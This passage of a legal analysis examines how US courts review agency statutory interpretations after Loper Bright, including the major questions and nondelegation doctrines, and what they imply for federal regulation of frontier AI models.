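| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| The court's own best reading, with Skidmore factors | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| The court's own best reading, without them | 34 | 19 | 56% |
| All cases | 91 | 52 | 57% |

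(The study gives 19 percent for the unambiguous statutes, but four wins in nineteen cases is 21 percent.)

Overall, agencies did about as well as they had under Skidmore and a good deal worse than under Chevron. The comparison is rough because Barnett and Walker studied only appeals courts, while the newer sample includes trial courts. Their 77.4 percent figure also excludes cases in which judges cited Chevron but did not apply it. With those included, agencies won about 71 percent. *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (Lucero 2026) reports that a Justice Department lawyer described the record more favorably in January 2026, saying that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

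The rows of the table differ much more than the totals do. When judges decided that Congress had given the agency discretion, the agency nearly always won, almost as often as at Chevron's second step. *Loper Bright in Action* (2025), from the congressional workplace office (OCWR), discusses one ruling that found such discretion and one that did not. In *Mayfield*, the Fifth Circuit held that the Labor Department could set a minimum salary for white-collar workers exempt from overtime pay, because the wage law tells the department to "define and delimit" the exemption. In *Moctezuma-Reyes*, the Sixth Circuit held that an immigration statute requiring "exceptional and extremely unusual hardship" gave the agency no such discretion, so the judges interpreted the phrase themselves. The government won that case too, under the judges' interpretation.

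This suggests that Congress could protect an AI agency's decisions fairly well by saying plainly that they are the agency's to make. But the 89 percent figure is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because how a case is categorized depends partly on the judge's conclusion. Judges may be more willing to find that an agency had discretion when they think it is right, and to call the statute clear when they think it is wrong.

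Skidmore made almost no difference to the results. Courts used its factors in fewer than a third of the cases where they could have, and in a few of those they used them against the agency, for instance because it had departed from its past practice. *De Novo Review Is Working* (Ryan Mulvey, Americans for Prosperity Foundation, 2026) argues that the Supreme Court now gives weight to an agency's view mainly when it is evidence of the statute's original meaning, as a longstanding and consistent practice can be. If Mulvey is right, a new AI agency reading a new statute would get little help from Skidmore, whatever its technical expertise.

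Mulvey sees the same numbers as good news, arguing that agencies lose more often because Chevron had encouraged them to go beyond their statutes. Mulvey also doubts that courts are supposed to ask first whether a statute is ambiguous, since Roberts told them to find the best reading either way. Mulvey seems right about Roberts's opinion, but Goodwin and Holm were describing what judges did, and in 19 cases judges stopped once they had found the statute clear.

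### Whether judges follow their politics

The Center for Progressive Reform returned to its data in October 2026. *Judicial Activism and Loper Bright* (2026) examines whether judges choose how to read a statute based on the result they want. A judge who dislikes a rule could find the statute unambiguous, and one who likes it could find that the statute grants the agency discretion. The paper excludes eight of the 91 cases, including the five that earlier rulings had settled, and sorts the other 83 by the party of the president who appointed the judge and the party of the administration whose interpretation was in dispute.

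Republican-appointed judges reviewed 39 agency interpretations from Democratic administrations. They found the statute unambiguous in 12 (31 percent) and found that it gave the agency discretion in 7 (18 percent). When they reviewed 14 interpretations from Republican administrations, they found the statute unambiguous in 3 (21 percent) and found discretion in another 3 (21 percent). Democratic-appointed judges found the statute unambiguous in 2 of 12 cases about Republican interpretations and 2 of 18 about Democratic ones. The authors see a troubling pattern but acknowledge that the data are too limited for firm conclusions.

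The evidence for even that is weak. If Republican appointees had found one more Republican interpretation contrary to a clear statute, their rate would have risen from 21 to 29 percent, nearly closing the gap. Mulvey makes a similar complaint in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Center for Progressive Reform Once Again Distorts Loper Bright and Judicial Review* (2026), noting that nearly 3,000 federal district court decisions now cite *Loper Bright*. Mulvey adds that the study has no baseline. Most of the interpretations came from Democratic administrations, and if those administrations are more likely to stretch their statutes, as Mulvey thinks, judges of any party would reject more of their interpretations.

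That explanation might be right, but the data don't test it either. Mulvey also argues that federal trial courts assign cases to judges at random, which makes it hard to infer whether plaintiffs are shopping for a friendly judge. This is less convincing, because plaintiffs can often choose which court to sue in, and some courthouses have had only one or two judges. The research Kagan cited in her dissent gives a better reason to worry than these 83 cases do. It found less partisan disagreement when judges used the Chevron test.

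All of these counts also have a selection problem, because judges rule only on disputes that parties take to court and don't settle. After 2024, agencies might stop defending bold readings of statutes, while companies might bring challenges they would once have thought hopeless. Win rates could then stay about the same even if the law had changed a lot. The counts also leave out rules that agencies decided not to write. Those may matter most for AI, since an agency that doubts its authority over models may never attempt a rule.

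### Technical judgments

Courts still defer strongly to agencies on scientific questions. The leading case is *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a nuclear power plant, it had to consider the environmental effects of the plant's fuel, including the waste. Nobody had yet built a permanent store for that waste, but the Commission told its licensing boards to assume that nothing would leak from such a store once it was sealed. An appeals court thought this gave too little weight to the uncertainty.

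The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Commission. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor noted that the Commission had discussed the uncertainty openly and had balanced the hopeful assumption with cautious ones, such as assuming that gases in the waste would escape before the store was sealed. She wrote that when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise "at the frontiers of science", a reviewing court must generally be "at its most deferential".

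The Court took a similar approach a year after *Loper Bright* in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board produced an environmental report of about 3,600 pages and then approved the railway. The D.C. Circuit found the report inadequate because it had not fully examined the effects of more drilling in the basin and more refining on the Gulf Coast. All eight justices who took part ruled for the Board. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, said that judges decide for themselves what a statute means, as *Loper Bright* requires, but that they should give the agency substantial deference on how much detail a report needs and how far it should trace a project's effects.

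Suppose an agency with power to restrict dangerous models predicted that one would let amateurs carry out attacks that now require experts. Nobody could fully test that prediction before release. *Baltimore Gas* suggests that a court should accept it if the agency has explained its evidence and acknowledged what it doesn't know.

An agency shouldn't rely too heavily on this deference. In both cases it helped a project go ahead, and a court might be more demanding when an agency uses a prediction to stop a company from doing something. In 2024 the Supreme Court suspended the EPA's air pollution rule even though the rule rested on extensive technical analysis. Courts also don't defer to an agency on whether it has power over AI models. It is less clear what they should do when an agency's reading of a statute itself rests on technical facts. Mulvey considers this one of the more pressing questions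 that *Loper Bright* left open, and thinks it could raise doubts about how *Baltimore Gas* fits with that decision.

### Agencies' readings of their own rules

*Loper Bright* did not address the deference courts give to agencies' readings of their own rules. Since *Bowles v. Seminole Rock* (1945), courts have often accepted an agency's reading when the rule is unclear. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court kept this doctrine by five votes to four but limited it. Under Kagan's opinion, a court defers only if the rule is still genuinely ambiguous after the judge has tried all the usual tools of interpretation and the agency's reading is reasonable. The reading must also be the agency's official position, draw on its expertise and reflect its considered judgment, so courts don't defer to a theory that the agency's lawyers invent for a lawsuit. Gorsuch objected, as Reason recounts, that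 judges would still have to accept readings that weren't the best.

*Beaird v. United States* could change this doctrine. In 2022, Dallas police arrested Kendrick Beaird, who had earlier felony convictions, with a pistol whose magazine held 17 rounds. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend more prison time if a gun like this can accept a "large capacity magazine". The guidelines don't define the phrase, but the US Sentencing Commission's commentary on them puts the threshold at more than 15 rounds. The trial judge followed the commentary and sentenced Beaird to six years. Beaird argues that 17 rounds is an ordinary magazine size.

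In *Stinson v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to treat the commentary to the Sentencing Guidelines much like an agency's reading of its own rule and follow it unless it is plainly wrong. *SCOTUS to Decide Effect of Kisor on Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) explains that appeals courts have since disagreed about whether *Kisor*'s limits apply to the commentary. The court that heard Beaird's appeal thought they did not, and that the commentary controls even when the guideline is clear. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States Supporting Vacatur* (2026) argues that the limits do apply, but that judges will still have to follow the commentary in many cases, probably including this one. Because no party would defend the appeals court's view, the Supreme Court invited an outside lawyer to argue that *Stinson* was still right.

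At the oral argument on October 13, 2026, Gorsuch worried that a ruling for the Commission would leave "a pretty big hole" in *Loper Bright*, because other agencies would claim the same power. According to Balls & Strikes' *Neil Seems Gorsuch Distressed That No One Wants To Overhaul Criminal Sentencing* (2026), most other justices seemed unconvinced. Roberts doubted that *Loper Bright* was relevant, since it concerned executive agencies interpreting statutes, while the Commission is part of the judicial branch and gives advice that judges may reject. Justice Samuel Alito asked how a judge was supposed to decide what counts as "large" without deferring to the Commission on "essentially a policy call". Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary* reported that some justices also feared that many prisoners would ask for new sentences. The Court had not ruled by early December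 2026.

Alito's question would come up in AI regulation too. Suppose an agency with the necessary power wrote a rule for models trained with "a very large amount" of computation, and later issued guidance that set the threshold at a specific number. The number would be a policy choice about which models are worth regulating, and a judge would have no good way to derive it from the word "large". Some judges have rejected numbers that agencies supplied this way. In 2021 the Sixth Circuit rejected sentencing commentary that valued each stolen gift card at no less than $500, because the guideline used only the word "loss".

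If the Supreme Court keeps *Kisor* as it is, an AI agency could adjust such details through guidance with some hope of deference. If the Court narrows or abandons *Kisor*, the agency would be wiser to put the number in the rule and go through notice and comment each time it wants to change it. That process is slow for a field where training runs grow every year. The ruling may well leave the question open if most of the justices agree with Roberts that the Sentencing Commission is a special case.

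### Removing rules

The Trump administration has also used *Loper Bright* to remove regulations, although much of the early commentary assumed that companies would use it against regulators. In April 2025 a presidential memorandum told agencies to look for rules that were unlawful under *Loper Bright* and several other Supreme Court decisions, and to repeal them without notice and comment where the good cause exception allowed it.

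The most prominent example is a rule on endangered species. The Endangered Species Act forbids people to "take" a protected animal, which includes harming it. For decades the government counted destroying a species' habitat as harm if it killed or injured the animals, and the Supreme Court upheld that definition 6–3 in *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995). In July 2026 the Fish and Wildlife Service and the fisheries service from the herring cases repealed it. *Trump bets Chevron's fall lets him rewrite rules for imperiled wildlife* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that the two agencies argued that an agency should ask whether a regulation matches "the single, best meaning of the statute", and that the definition did not.

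Environmental groups have sued. Jane Davenport, a lawyer for Defenders of Wildlife, one of the groups, told Stevenson that *Loper Bright* made interpretation "the court's job, not the agency's job". *Loper Bright* also left earlier Chevron rulings in place. The agencies answer that in *Sweet Home* the justices found the old definition reasonable but did not hold that it was the only lawful one. Other lawyers reply that the justices did much more than defer in that 1995 case, because they consulted dictionaries and analyzed the act themselves.

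Davenport's point goes a little too far. Agencies have to interpret statutes to apply them, and an agency that believes its own rule is unlawful has good reason to reconsider it. But the agencies' reading gets no deference in court either. They have to persuade judges that the best reading of "harm" to an animal excludes destroying its habitat, and under Skidmore the government's long-held opposite view will count against them. The administration might have had an easier time under Chevron, when it could have argued that both definitions were permissible and that it preferred the narrower one, as the FCC did each time it changed its position on broadband.

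Another case suggests that judges will not let an administration drop a rule just by calling it a legal error. The Biden EPA had tightened the national limit on fine particles in the air, and industry groups and states sued. After the change of president, the EPA switched sides and asked the appeals court in Washington to strike down the limit, citing *Loper Bright*. The court upheld the limit in June 2026. Kevin Minoli, a former acting general counsel of the EPA, told Stevenson that judges who fill the gaps in statutes themselves will sometimes favor regulation.

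## Power plants, tariffs and the major questions doctrine

The major questions doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress for agency decisions of vast economic or political significance, so an agency can lose even if its reading of the statute is natural. For AI, the doctrine could be a bigger obstacle than the end of Chevron deference, because strict controls on frontier models would affect a very large industry, and Congress wrote most current statutes before such models existed.

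### The Clean Power Plan

The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act has the EPA set limits on power plant emissions that reflect the "best system of emission reduction". The EPA had usually interpreted "system" to mean something that made a plant run more cleanly, such as better equipment. In 2015, under President Obama, it issued the Clean Power Plan, which also counted shifting electricity production from coal to gas, wind and solar as a "system". This gave plant owners a choice between producing less electricity and subsidizing cleaner generation, according to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a paper on the legal obstacles to restricting dangerous AI.

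The Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016, and it never took effect. In 2022 the Court ruled 6–3 that the EPA had no power to issue it. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, accepted that a shift between fuels could fit the definition of a "system", but he doubted that Congress had meant it to, for several reasons. The plan would have cost billions of dollars in compliance and pushed the whole country away from coal. The EPA had also based it on an old and little-used part of the act, under which it had never claimed a similar power. And Congress had repeatedly considered and declined to enact a trading scheme for carbon emissions, which would have had much the same effect.

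The Court had already reasoned this way in other cases. It had held that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco as a drug, that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could not ban evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration could not impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million workers. In 2023 it held that the power to "waive or modify" student aid rules did not let the Secretary of Education cancel $430 billion of student debt.

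### The tariff case

In February 2026 the Court considered a much larger claim, this time by a president. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, a president who declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad may block, regulate or prohibit various dealings in foreign property, including imports. President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and imposed tariffs of at least 10 percent on goods from every trading partner. At one point the rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), Trump in practice used the tariffs to pressure other countries.

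IEEPA does not mention tariffs. The government relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are sixteen words apart. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six justices held that these words do not authorize tariffs. All six relied on ordinary statutory interpretation. IEEPA lists nine things the president may do, and none of them is raising money. The government also could not name any other statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, may regulate trading in securities but cannot tax it.

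Roberts added a section on major questions, which only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined. He argued that when Congress lets presidents impose tariffs, it does so explicitly and with limits, such as a 15 percent cap and a 150-day limit. No president had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost fifty years. The stakes were also far higher than in the student loan case, since the government cited projections that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion. Roberts refused the government's request to exempt emergency statutes from the doctrine, partly because emergencies are easy to declare and slow to end. The first emergency declared under IEEPA, over the Iranian hostage crisis, is still in force.

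Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the section unnecessary because the government lost under the normal rules. Justice Kavanaugh dissented with Justices Thomas and Alito. He pointed out that President Nixon had imposed a 10 percent tariff in 1971 and defended it in court under an earlier statute with the same wording. He also thought it odd that a president could ban every import from China under IEEPA but could not impose a one-dollar tariff on them.

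There was therefore no majority for applying the doctrine to the tariffs, but six justices would probably still apply it against an agency in a purely domestic case. Kavanaugh called himself a strong proponent of the doctrine and dissented because he thought the president satisfied it or was exempt from it.

### Three accounts of the doctrine

The justices also disagree about what the doctrine is. Gorsuch treats it as a clear-statement rule, under which the government loses unless Congress has plainly granted the power. He bases the rule on the Constitution's grant of legislative power to Congress, and compares it to older rules about people and bodies that act on delegated authority. One of his examples is the town of Cahaba, Alabama, whose charter let it license liquor sellers. The town charged $1,000 for a license and eventually jailed a man who had not bought one. In 1857 a court held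 that the price amounted to a ban on selling liquor, and that the charter had not expressly authorized one.

Gorsuch also makes a practical argument. If judges wrongly read a statute as giving the president a power, Congress will struggle to take it back, because the president can veto the bill. The opposite mistake should be easier to correct, since a president who wants the power will sign a bill granting it. This is probably his best argument, although it assumes that Congress can pass a bill at all.

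Barrett regards the doctrine as ordinary reading in context. She imagines a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the kids have fun. The babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. The trip is fun, but few people would think the parent had authorized it. Barrett argues that a reasonable reader who knows the Constitution similarly expects Congress to make the biggest policy decisions itself. Other clues can overcome that expectation, so Congress does not always have to grant the power explicitly.

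Gorsuch replied that the trip seems wrong only because the babysitter is using someone else's authority, and that nobody would object if the children's other parent had taken them. He also doubted that common sense explains the tobacco case. The statute defined a drug as something "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", which fits nicotine well. Barrett answered that she had never relied on common sense alone. She objected that judges make policy if they reject the most natural reading of a statute to protect Congress.

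Kagan thinks the Court has used the doctrine to override statutes. In her *West Virginia* dissent she described it as a special rule that had "magically" appeared, and argued that Congress writes broad grants of power on purpose, because its members know they often understand too little about a subject to regulate it sensibly. She prefers to read the words in the context of the whole statute and apply some common sense about how Congress delegates. In the tariff case she combined IEEPA's nine verbs with the eleven kinds of transaction they apply to, which makes 99 possible actions. Ninety-eight of them do not raise revenue, so she doubted that the remaining one, "regulate importation", did.

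Gorsuch said that Kagan had all but adopted the doctrine, since she too noted how large and new the claimed power was. She wrote that she almost regretted to inform him that she was not a convert. Their methods overlap, but Kagan treats a power's size and novelty only as evidence of what Congress meant, which clear enough wording can outweigh even if that wording is general.

After *Loper Bright*, this disagreement matters in fewer cases. The major questions doctrine used to deny agencies Chevron deference in the biggest cases. Now agencies never get that deference, so an agency with the weaker reading loses even without the doctrine. The doctrine changes the result only if the judge thinks the agency's reading is the best one but Congress did not speak clearly enough. Gorsuch's rule would then require the judge to reject that reading, which is hard to reconcile with Roberts's insistence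 in *Loper Bright* that only the best reading is permissible. Barrett's version avoids this problem, but it is less clear what it adds to ordinary interpretation.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, explains the doctrine as part of a wider effort by the Court to make clear who is responsible for government decisions. Another part is *Trump v. Slaughter*, the June 2026 ruling that ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from being fired by the president. Caputo agrees that government has become too complex to oversee, but thinks the Court's remedy weakens expert agencies just as advanced AI makes them more necessary. Gorsuch's partial answer is that agency experts report to presidents, who want more power, and *Slaughter* strengthens this point because presidents can now fire the heads of those agencies more freely.

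### Does the doctrine reach national security?

Much of the government's work on frontier AI concerns national security, where the doctrine's reach is unsettled. In a 2025 concurrence in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, Kavanaugh argued that it should not apply to national security or foreign policy. He reasoned that the doctrine is partly a guess about what Congress intends, and that in those fields Congress usually intends to give the president "substantial authority and flexibility". In his dissent in the tariff case, he added that the Court had never before applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute. After the September 11 attacks, Congress authorized the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Court read this to allow the detention of enemy fighters, which the statute did not mention.

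Roberts answered mainly that tariffs are a special case. The Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose them in peacetime, and the government had conceded this. A Lawfare analysis calls that concession the case's "structural foundation" and suggests that the doctrine may be more fragile than the result implies. Roberts expressly left open the question of other powers that affect foreign affairs.

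Gorsuch proposed a narrower exception than Kavanaugh's. He thought the doctrine may have less force if the president also has his own constitutional power over the matter, such as command of the armed forces, and that this explained *Hamdi*. He argued that "foreign affairs" is too loose a category, because climate change and the pandemic were global problems, yet the Court had applied the doctrine to both. Kavanaugh replied that lawyers have never agreed on which powers the president holds independently, so Gorsuch's test would cause chaos.

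The opinions suggest roughly this division:

| Justices | Domestic regulation | National security and foreign affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | Apply the doctrine | Applied it to tariffs; other powers left open |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Apply the doctrine | Would not apply it |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | Ordinary interpretation | Ordinary interpretation |

Six justices might therefore be willing to interpret a national-security statute without requiring especially clear wording, three because they would exempt national security from the major questions doctrine and three because they dislike the doctrine in every field. The government would still have to show that the statute's text supports it, and three of those six ruled against the president in the tariff case because they found that the text did not.

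The government would also have to show that its AI rule belongs in this category. Gorsuch's worry about breadth seems justified, since almost any capable model could help a foreign hacker, and officials could describe most AI rules as national-security measures. Kavanaugh might also reject that description. He stressed that IEEPA itself is directly about foreign affairs, and an agency does not turn a general safety statute into a foreign affairs statute by mentioning China.

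### A license to train

Suppose that in 1974 Congress let an agency set "requirements necessary for the safe operation of hazardous industrial facilities", and the agency has used this power for refineries and chemical plants. It now decides that a data center training a frontier model is such a facility. It forbids anyone to train a model with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold, without a license, and a developer sues.

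The developer would first argue that the rule is significant. Mark and Scher note that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, while the Court thought nearly $50 billion was enough in the eviction case. The agency could reply that investment in an industry is not the cost of a rule, and that only a handful of companies train models this large. That is a fair point about cost, but an agency that can refuse a license can prevent the most capable models from being built, and a court would probably find that power significant whatever the paperwork cost.

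The developer would then point out that the statute is more than fifty years old and that the agency has never applied it to software. The agency has a better answer to this than the president had in the tariff case. Before the tariffs in that case, no president had used IEEPA to tax imports, though there had always been imports to tax. Frontier models did not exist in 1974 or in 2010, so the agency's failure to license them then is weak evidence about its powers. That answer might not be enough, because in the workplace vaccine case the Court held it against OSHA that it had never issued such a broad health rule, even though COVID-19 was new.

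Congress's failure to act is harder to interpret. It has considered many AI bills but has not given any agency general power over frontier models. If it had repeatedly voted down a licensing scheme, the developer could compare this to the carbon trading bills. But bills also fail because members run out of time or disagree about something else, such as whether federal law should displace state law, so the developer would need to show that Congress had rejected licensing in particular.

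The justices also ask whether a rule matches the agency's expertise and whether the agency is relying on an obscure provision. This agency knows about explosions and toxic leaks, but it probably employs few people who understand model training. The provision it relies on is central to the statute. Neither point would settle the case. Gorsuch agreed that tariffs were within the president's area of expertise but still ruled against him. He also treats very general words with as much suspicion as obscure ones.

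The agency would very likely lose. Gorsuch would find no clear statement from Congress granting it this power. Barrett might think a chemical safety inspector who licenses AI models has exceeded their authority, like the babysitter in her example who takes the children to an amusement park. Kagan might rule against the agency too, because the "safe operation" of a facility suggests a danger from the building, while the main danger from a model comes from what it does, or what people do with it, after training.

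If the statute instead covered "any technology that poses an unreasonable risk to the public", the three accounts could produce different results. Those words fit a dangerous model quite well, so Kagan might uphold the license. Gorsuch would probably still reject it. Barrett would look for further clues, such as whether Congress had included licensing among the agency's powers.

### Does licensing need a new statute?

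In September 2025, Mark and Scher considered a system in which developers would need the government's approval to train a model, release its weights or sell access to it. They wrote that they had "no doubt" the major questions doctrine would apply, and they concluded that no agency has the necessary authority. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards, cannot enforce them or punish anyone. The Food and Drug Administration can regulate AI in medical devices, and the Federal Aviation Administration can regulate it in aircraft, but neither can control the general-purpose models behind those uses.

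Mark and Scher look most closely at the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden used for part of his 2023 executive order on AI. The act lets the president require companies to fill defense orders first, stop people from hoarding scarce materials, and collect information from companies. They think a generous reading might let the government demand reports on large training runs. They do not think it could support a ban on releasing a model, because the act is meant to secure supplies. Advanced chips might be scarce, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them.

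This part of their argument is stronger than the part about major questions. It depends on the Defense Production Act's purpose and the powers it lists, so even a judge who rejects the doctrine could accept it. Their case for the doctrine relies on the size of the AI industry, which doesn't show how much any particular rule would matter. A narrow rule on how developers store the weights of their most capable models, for example, might not raise a major question.

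The best argument on the other side starts from *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), which Kavanaugh cites in his dissent. The Court upheld a COVID-19 vaccine requirement for millions of healthcare workers under a statute that let the health department set safety requirements for healthcare facilities but did not mention vaccines. So Congress does not always have to name a measure, even a major one. A government lawyer could look for a statute that gives an agency broad power over the security of some technology, and argue that licensing a few of the riskiest training runs is a new use of a familiar power. If the statute concerned national security, the lawyer could add Kavanaugh's argument that the doctrine does not apply.

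That might be enough to save some narrower measures. For example, the Commerce Department reportedly needed only its export powers to impose the June restrictions on two Anthropic models. The argument is much weaker for a general license to train models. The federal government had long imposed safety conditions on healthcare facilities, and states commonly required healthcare workers to be vaccinated, but nothing similar exists for training models. A national-security exception would remove the need for especially clear authorization, but the government would still need a statute whose words covered American companies training models domestically.

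Emergency powers have a similar gap. Mark and Scher acknowledge that these powers might cover dangerous AI in a true emergency. But IEEPA requires a threat mostly from outside the United States, and it covers property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. A model that an American company trained at home with American money could fall outside the law.

Mark and Scher therefore seem right about a general licensing system, although existing law probably allows more restrictions on particular models than their conclusion suggests. A statute that plainly required a license would satisfy Gorsuch, Barrett and Kagan, provided it stayed within the constitutional limit on how much Congress may delegate. The statute should specify when the agency may refuse a license, because Cahaba had express power to license liquor sellers and still lost for using that power to stop them from selling.

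## The telephone-subsidy case and limits on what Congress may delegate

Even if a statute plainly let an agency license frontier models, a developer could argue that Congress had given away too much of its power. The Constitution grants "all legislative Powers" to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not pass them on, though courts have almost always let it delegate as much as it likes.

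### The intelligible principle

The modern test for delegation comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *J.W. Hampton & Co. v. United States* (1928). The Tariff Act of 1922 let the president adjust import duties to offset differences in production costs between the United States and competing countries. The president could act only after the Tariff Commission investigated, and could not change a duty by more than half. An importer of barium dioxide, on which Congress had set a duty of four cents a pound, argued that only Congress could change the rate. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote for a unanimous Court that Congress may delegate if it lays down an "intelligible principle" to follow, and that equalizing costs was such a principle.

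The Court has struck down delegations on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. Both delegations were in the National Industrial Recovery Act, an early New Deal law. The provision in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* let the president ban shipments of certain petroleum products but did not say when or why he should. The provision in *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* let him approve "codes of fair competition" for trades across the country, with little more guidance than a general aim of reviving the economy.

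Otherwise the Court has accepted very loose instructions from Congress. Agencies may set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health", fix "just and reasonable" rates, and regulate broadcasting in the "public interest". Judges read such phrases together with the rest of the statute, which usually narrows their meaning.

How much guidance Congress must give depends on how much power it delegates. An agency needs hardly any guidance to define "country elevators", which store grain, but it needs more to write rules that affect the whole economy. Justice Scalia called this "a question of degree", which may be why the Court has so rarely found that Congress went too far.

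In 2019 a stricter test seemed likely. *Gundy v. United States* concerned a law that required sex offenders to register, but left the attorney general to decide how it applied to people convicted before Congress passed it. The Court upheld the law, but Justice Gorsuch, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas, dissented and proposed returning to older limits. Under those limits, Congress could set a policy and let others fill in the details, make a rule depend on facts that the executive finds, or assign the executive tasks that were never legislative. Justice Alito, who voted to uphold the law, said he was also willing to reconsider the test. According to the Harvard Law Review's *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, commentators then speculated that the nondelegation doctrine might be revived, but the next big case disappointed them.

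### A charge on the phone bill

The telephone-subsidy case is the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Phone companies earn more in cities than in the countryside, where each line costs more to provide. For much of the twentieth century, regulators dealt with this by keeping long-distance and business rates high so that local and residential rates could stay low. Competition made that harder, and in 1996 Congress required every interstate carrier to contribute to a fund instead. The fund lowers phone bills for poor households, supports networks in expensive rural areas, and pays for connections at schools, libraries and rural hospitals.

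Congress did not say how much carriers must pay. Each quarter, the FCC sets a rate by dividing the fund's projected expenses by the carriers' projected revenue. A private nonprofit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, prepares the projections. Each carrier pays that rate on its own projected revenue and may pass the cost on to its customers. The rate rose from less than 4 percent in 1998 to nearly 37 percent in 2025, partly because people spend less on long-distance calls.

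Consumers' Research, a nonprofit group, asked the FCC to set the rate for early 2022 at zero instead of 25.2 percent. Together with a carrier and several consumers, it argued that the contributions were a tax, that Congress had to set the rate or at least a cap, and that the FCC had unlawfully passed part of the job to a private company. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, doubted that either delegation, from Congress to the FCC or from the FCC to the company, was lawful. It held that the combination was unconstitutional without ruling on each separately.

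### A floor and a ceiling

The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. Justice Kagan wrote the opinion, joined by Roberts and by Justice Kavanaugh, who had taken no part in *Gundy*. She rejected a special rule for taxes because the Court had refused to create one in *J.W. Hampton* and again in 1989. Banking regulators also fund themselves through charges on banks, with no dollar limit. Kagan thought such a limit would mean little anyway, because the challengers' rule would allow Congress to let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion but not to tell it to collect only what a tightly defined program costs.

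The statute requires contributions to be "sufficient" to support universal service. The challengers read this as setting a minimum but no maximum. Kagan read it as setting both, since an amount well above what the program needs is excessive. A friend asked to order "sufficient" food for five people would not be following instructions by ordering 500 boxes of pizza.

The ceiling constrains the FCC only if the program itself has limits. Otherwise the FCC could design an enormous program and collect enough to pay for it. Kagan found those limits in the rest of the statute, where Congress had named the people and institutions that should benefit. The services also had to be affordable, already used by a substantial majority of residential customers, and essential to education, health or safety.

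The statute describes universal service as an "evolving level" of service, and the challengers thought this let the FCC redefine the program as it pleased. Kagan replied that the FCC could change the services but not the criteria for choosing them. If Congress had promised everyone a landline in 1996, the program would be obsolete by now. By the same reasoning, Congress could probably let an agency keep raising a compute threshold in an AI statute, or replace it with a better measure, as long as the statute specifies what the measure is supposed to identify.

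### Gorsuch's dissent

Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Alito, agreed that greater powers require more guidance from Congress, and he began with the power at stake, taxation. It is among the government's greatest powers, and the Constitution requires revenue bills to start in the House of Representatives, originally the only chamber that voters elected directly. As far as he could tell, the Court had never let an agency impose a domestic tax unless Congress had set the rate. Congress had sometimes capped the total instead, but the phone statute set neither a rate nor a cap.

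He also thought Kagan had invented the limits she found. The statute tells the FCC to "consider" whether a service is essential and widely used, and the FCC had said for years that a service did not have to meet every criterion. On that reading, the agency has to trade the criteria off against each other, which Gorsuch compared to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. In 1996 the FCC was debating whether to subsidize touch-tone phones. It has since paid for broadband and announced support for Wi-Fi on school buses, and Gorsuch calculated that annual spending had nearly doubled after inflation. (Kagan answered that he had started counting in 1998, when some programs were barely running. From 1999 onward the increase was small.)

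Gorsuch did not accept the comparisons with other statutes. He argued that banks pay fees, which are naturally limited by the cost the payer imposes or the benefit it receives. In his view, "just and reasonable" has a definite meaning for utility prices because courts and regulators have long used the phrase there, but it would mean very little if Congress let the Secretary of Education set a "just and reasonable" tax on university endowments. He thought even the absurd $5 trillion cap would do some good, because members of Congress would have to defend it to voters and so would never vote for it.

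Gorsuch's broader argument matters more for AI. The major questions doctrine and *Loper Bright* keep agencies within the power Congress has granted, but neither stops Congress from clearly handing over its power when it tires of making hard choices. Only a nondelegation rule can do that, and Gorsuch thought the Court's current one was too weak.

Gorsuch seems to be right about the word "consider". Kagan's reading depends heavily on the idea that judges should, if they can, interpret a statute so that it is constitutional. That may be a good reason to narrow a statute, but it can leave an agency with less power than Congress meant to give it. Gorsuch's argument about taxes is less convincing, and it would rarely apply to AI rules, since most of them would require tests or precautions. A charge that covered the government's cost of testing a developer's models would presumably count as a fee,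 and he accepts fees.

### Nondelegation since June 2025

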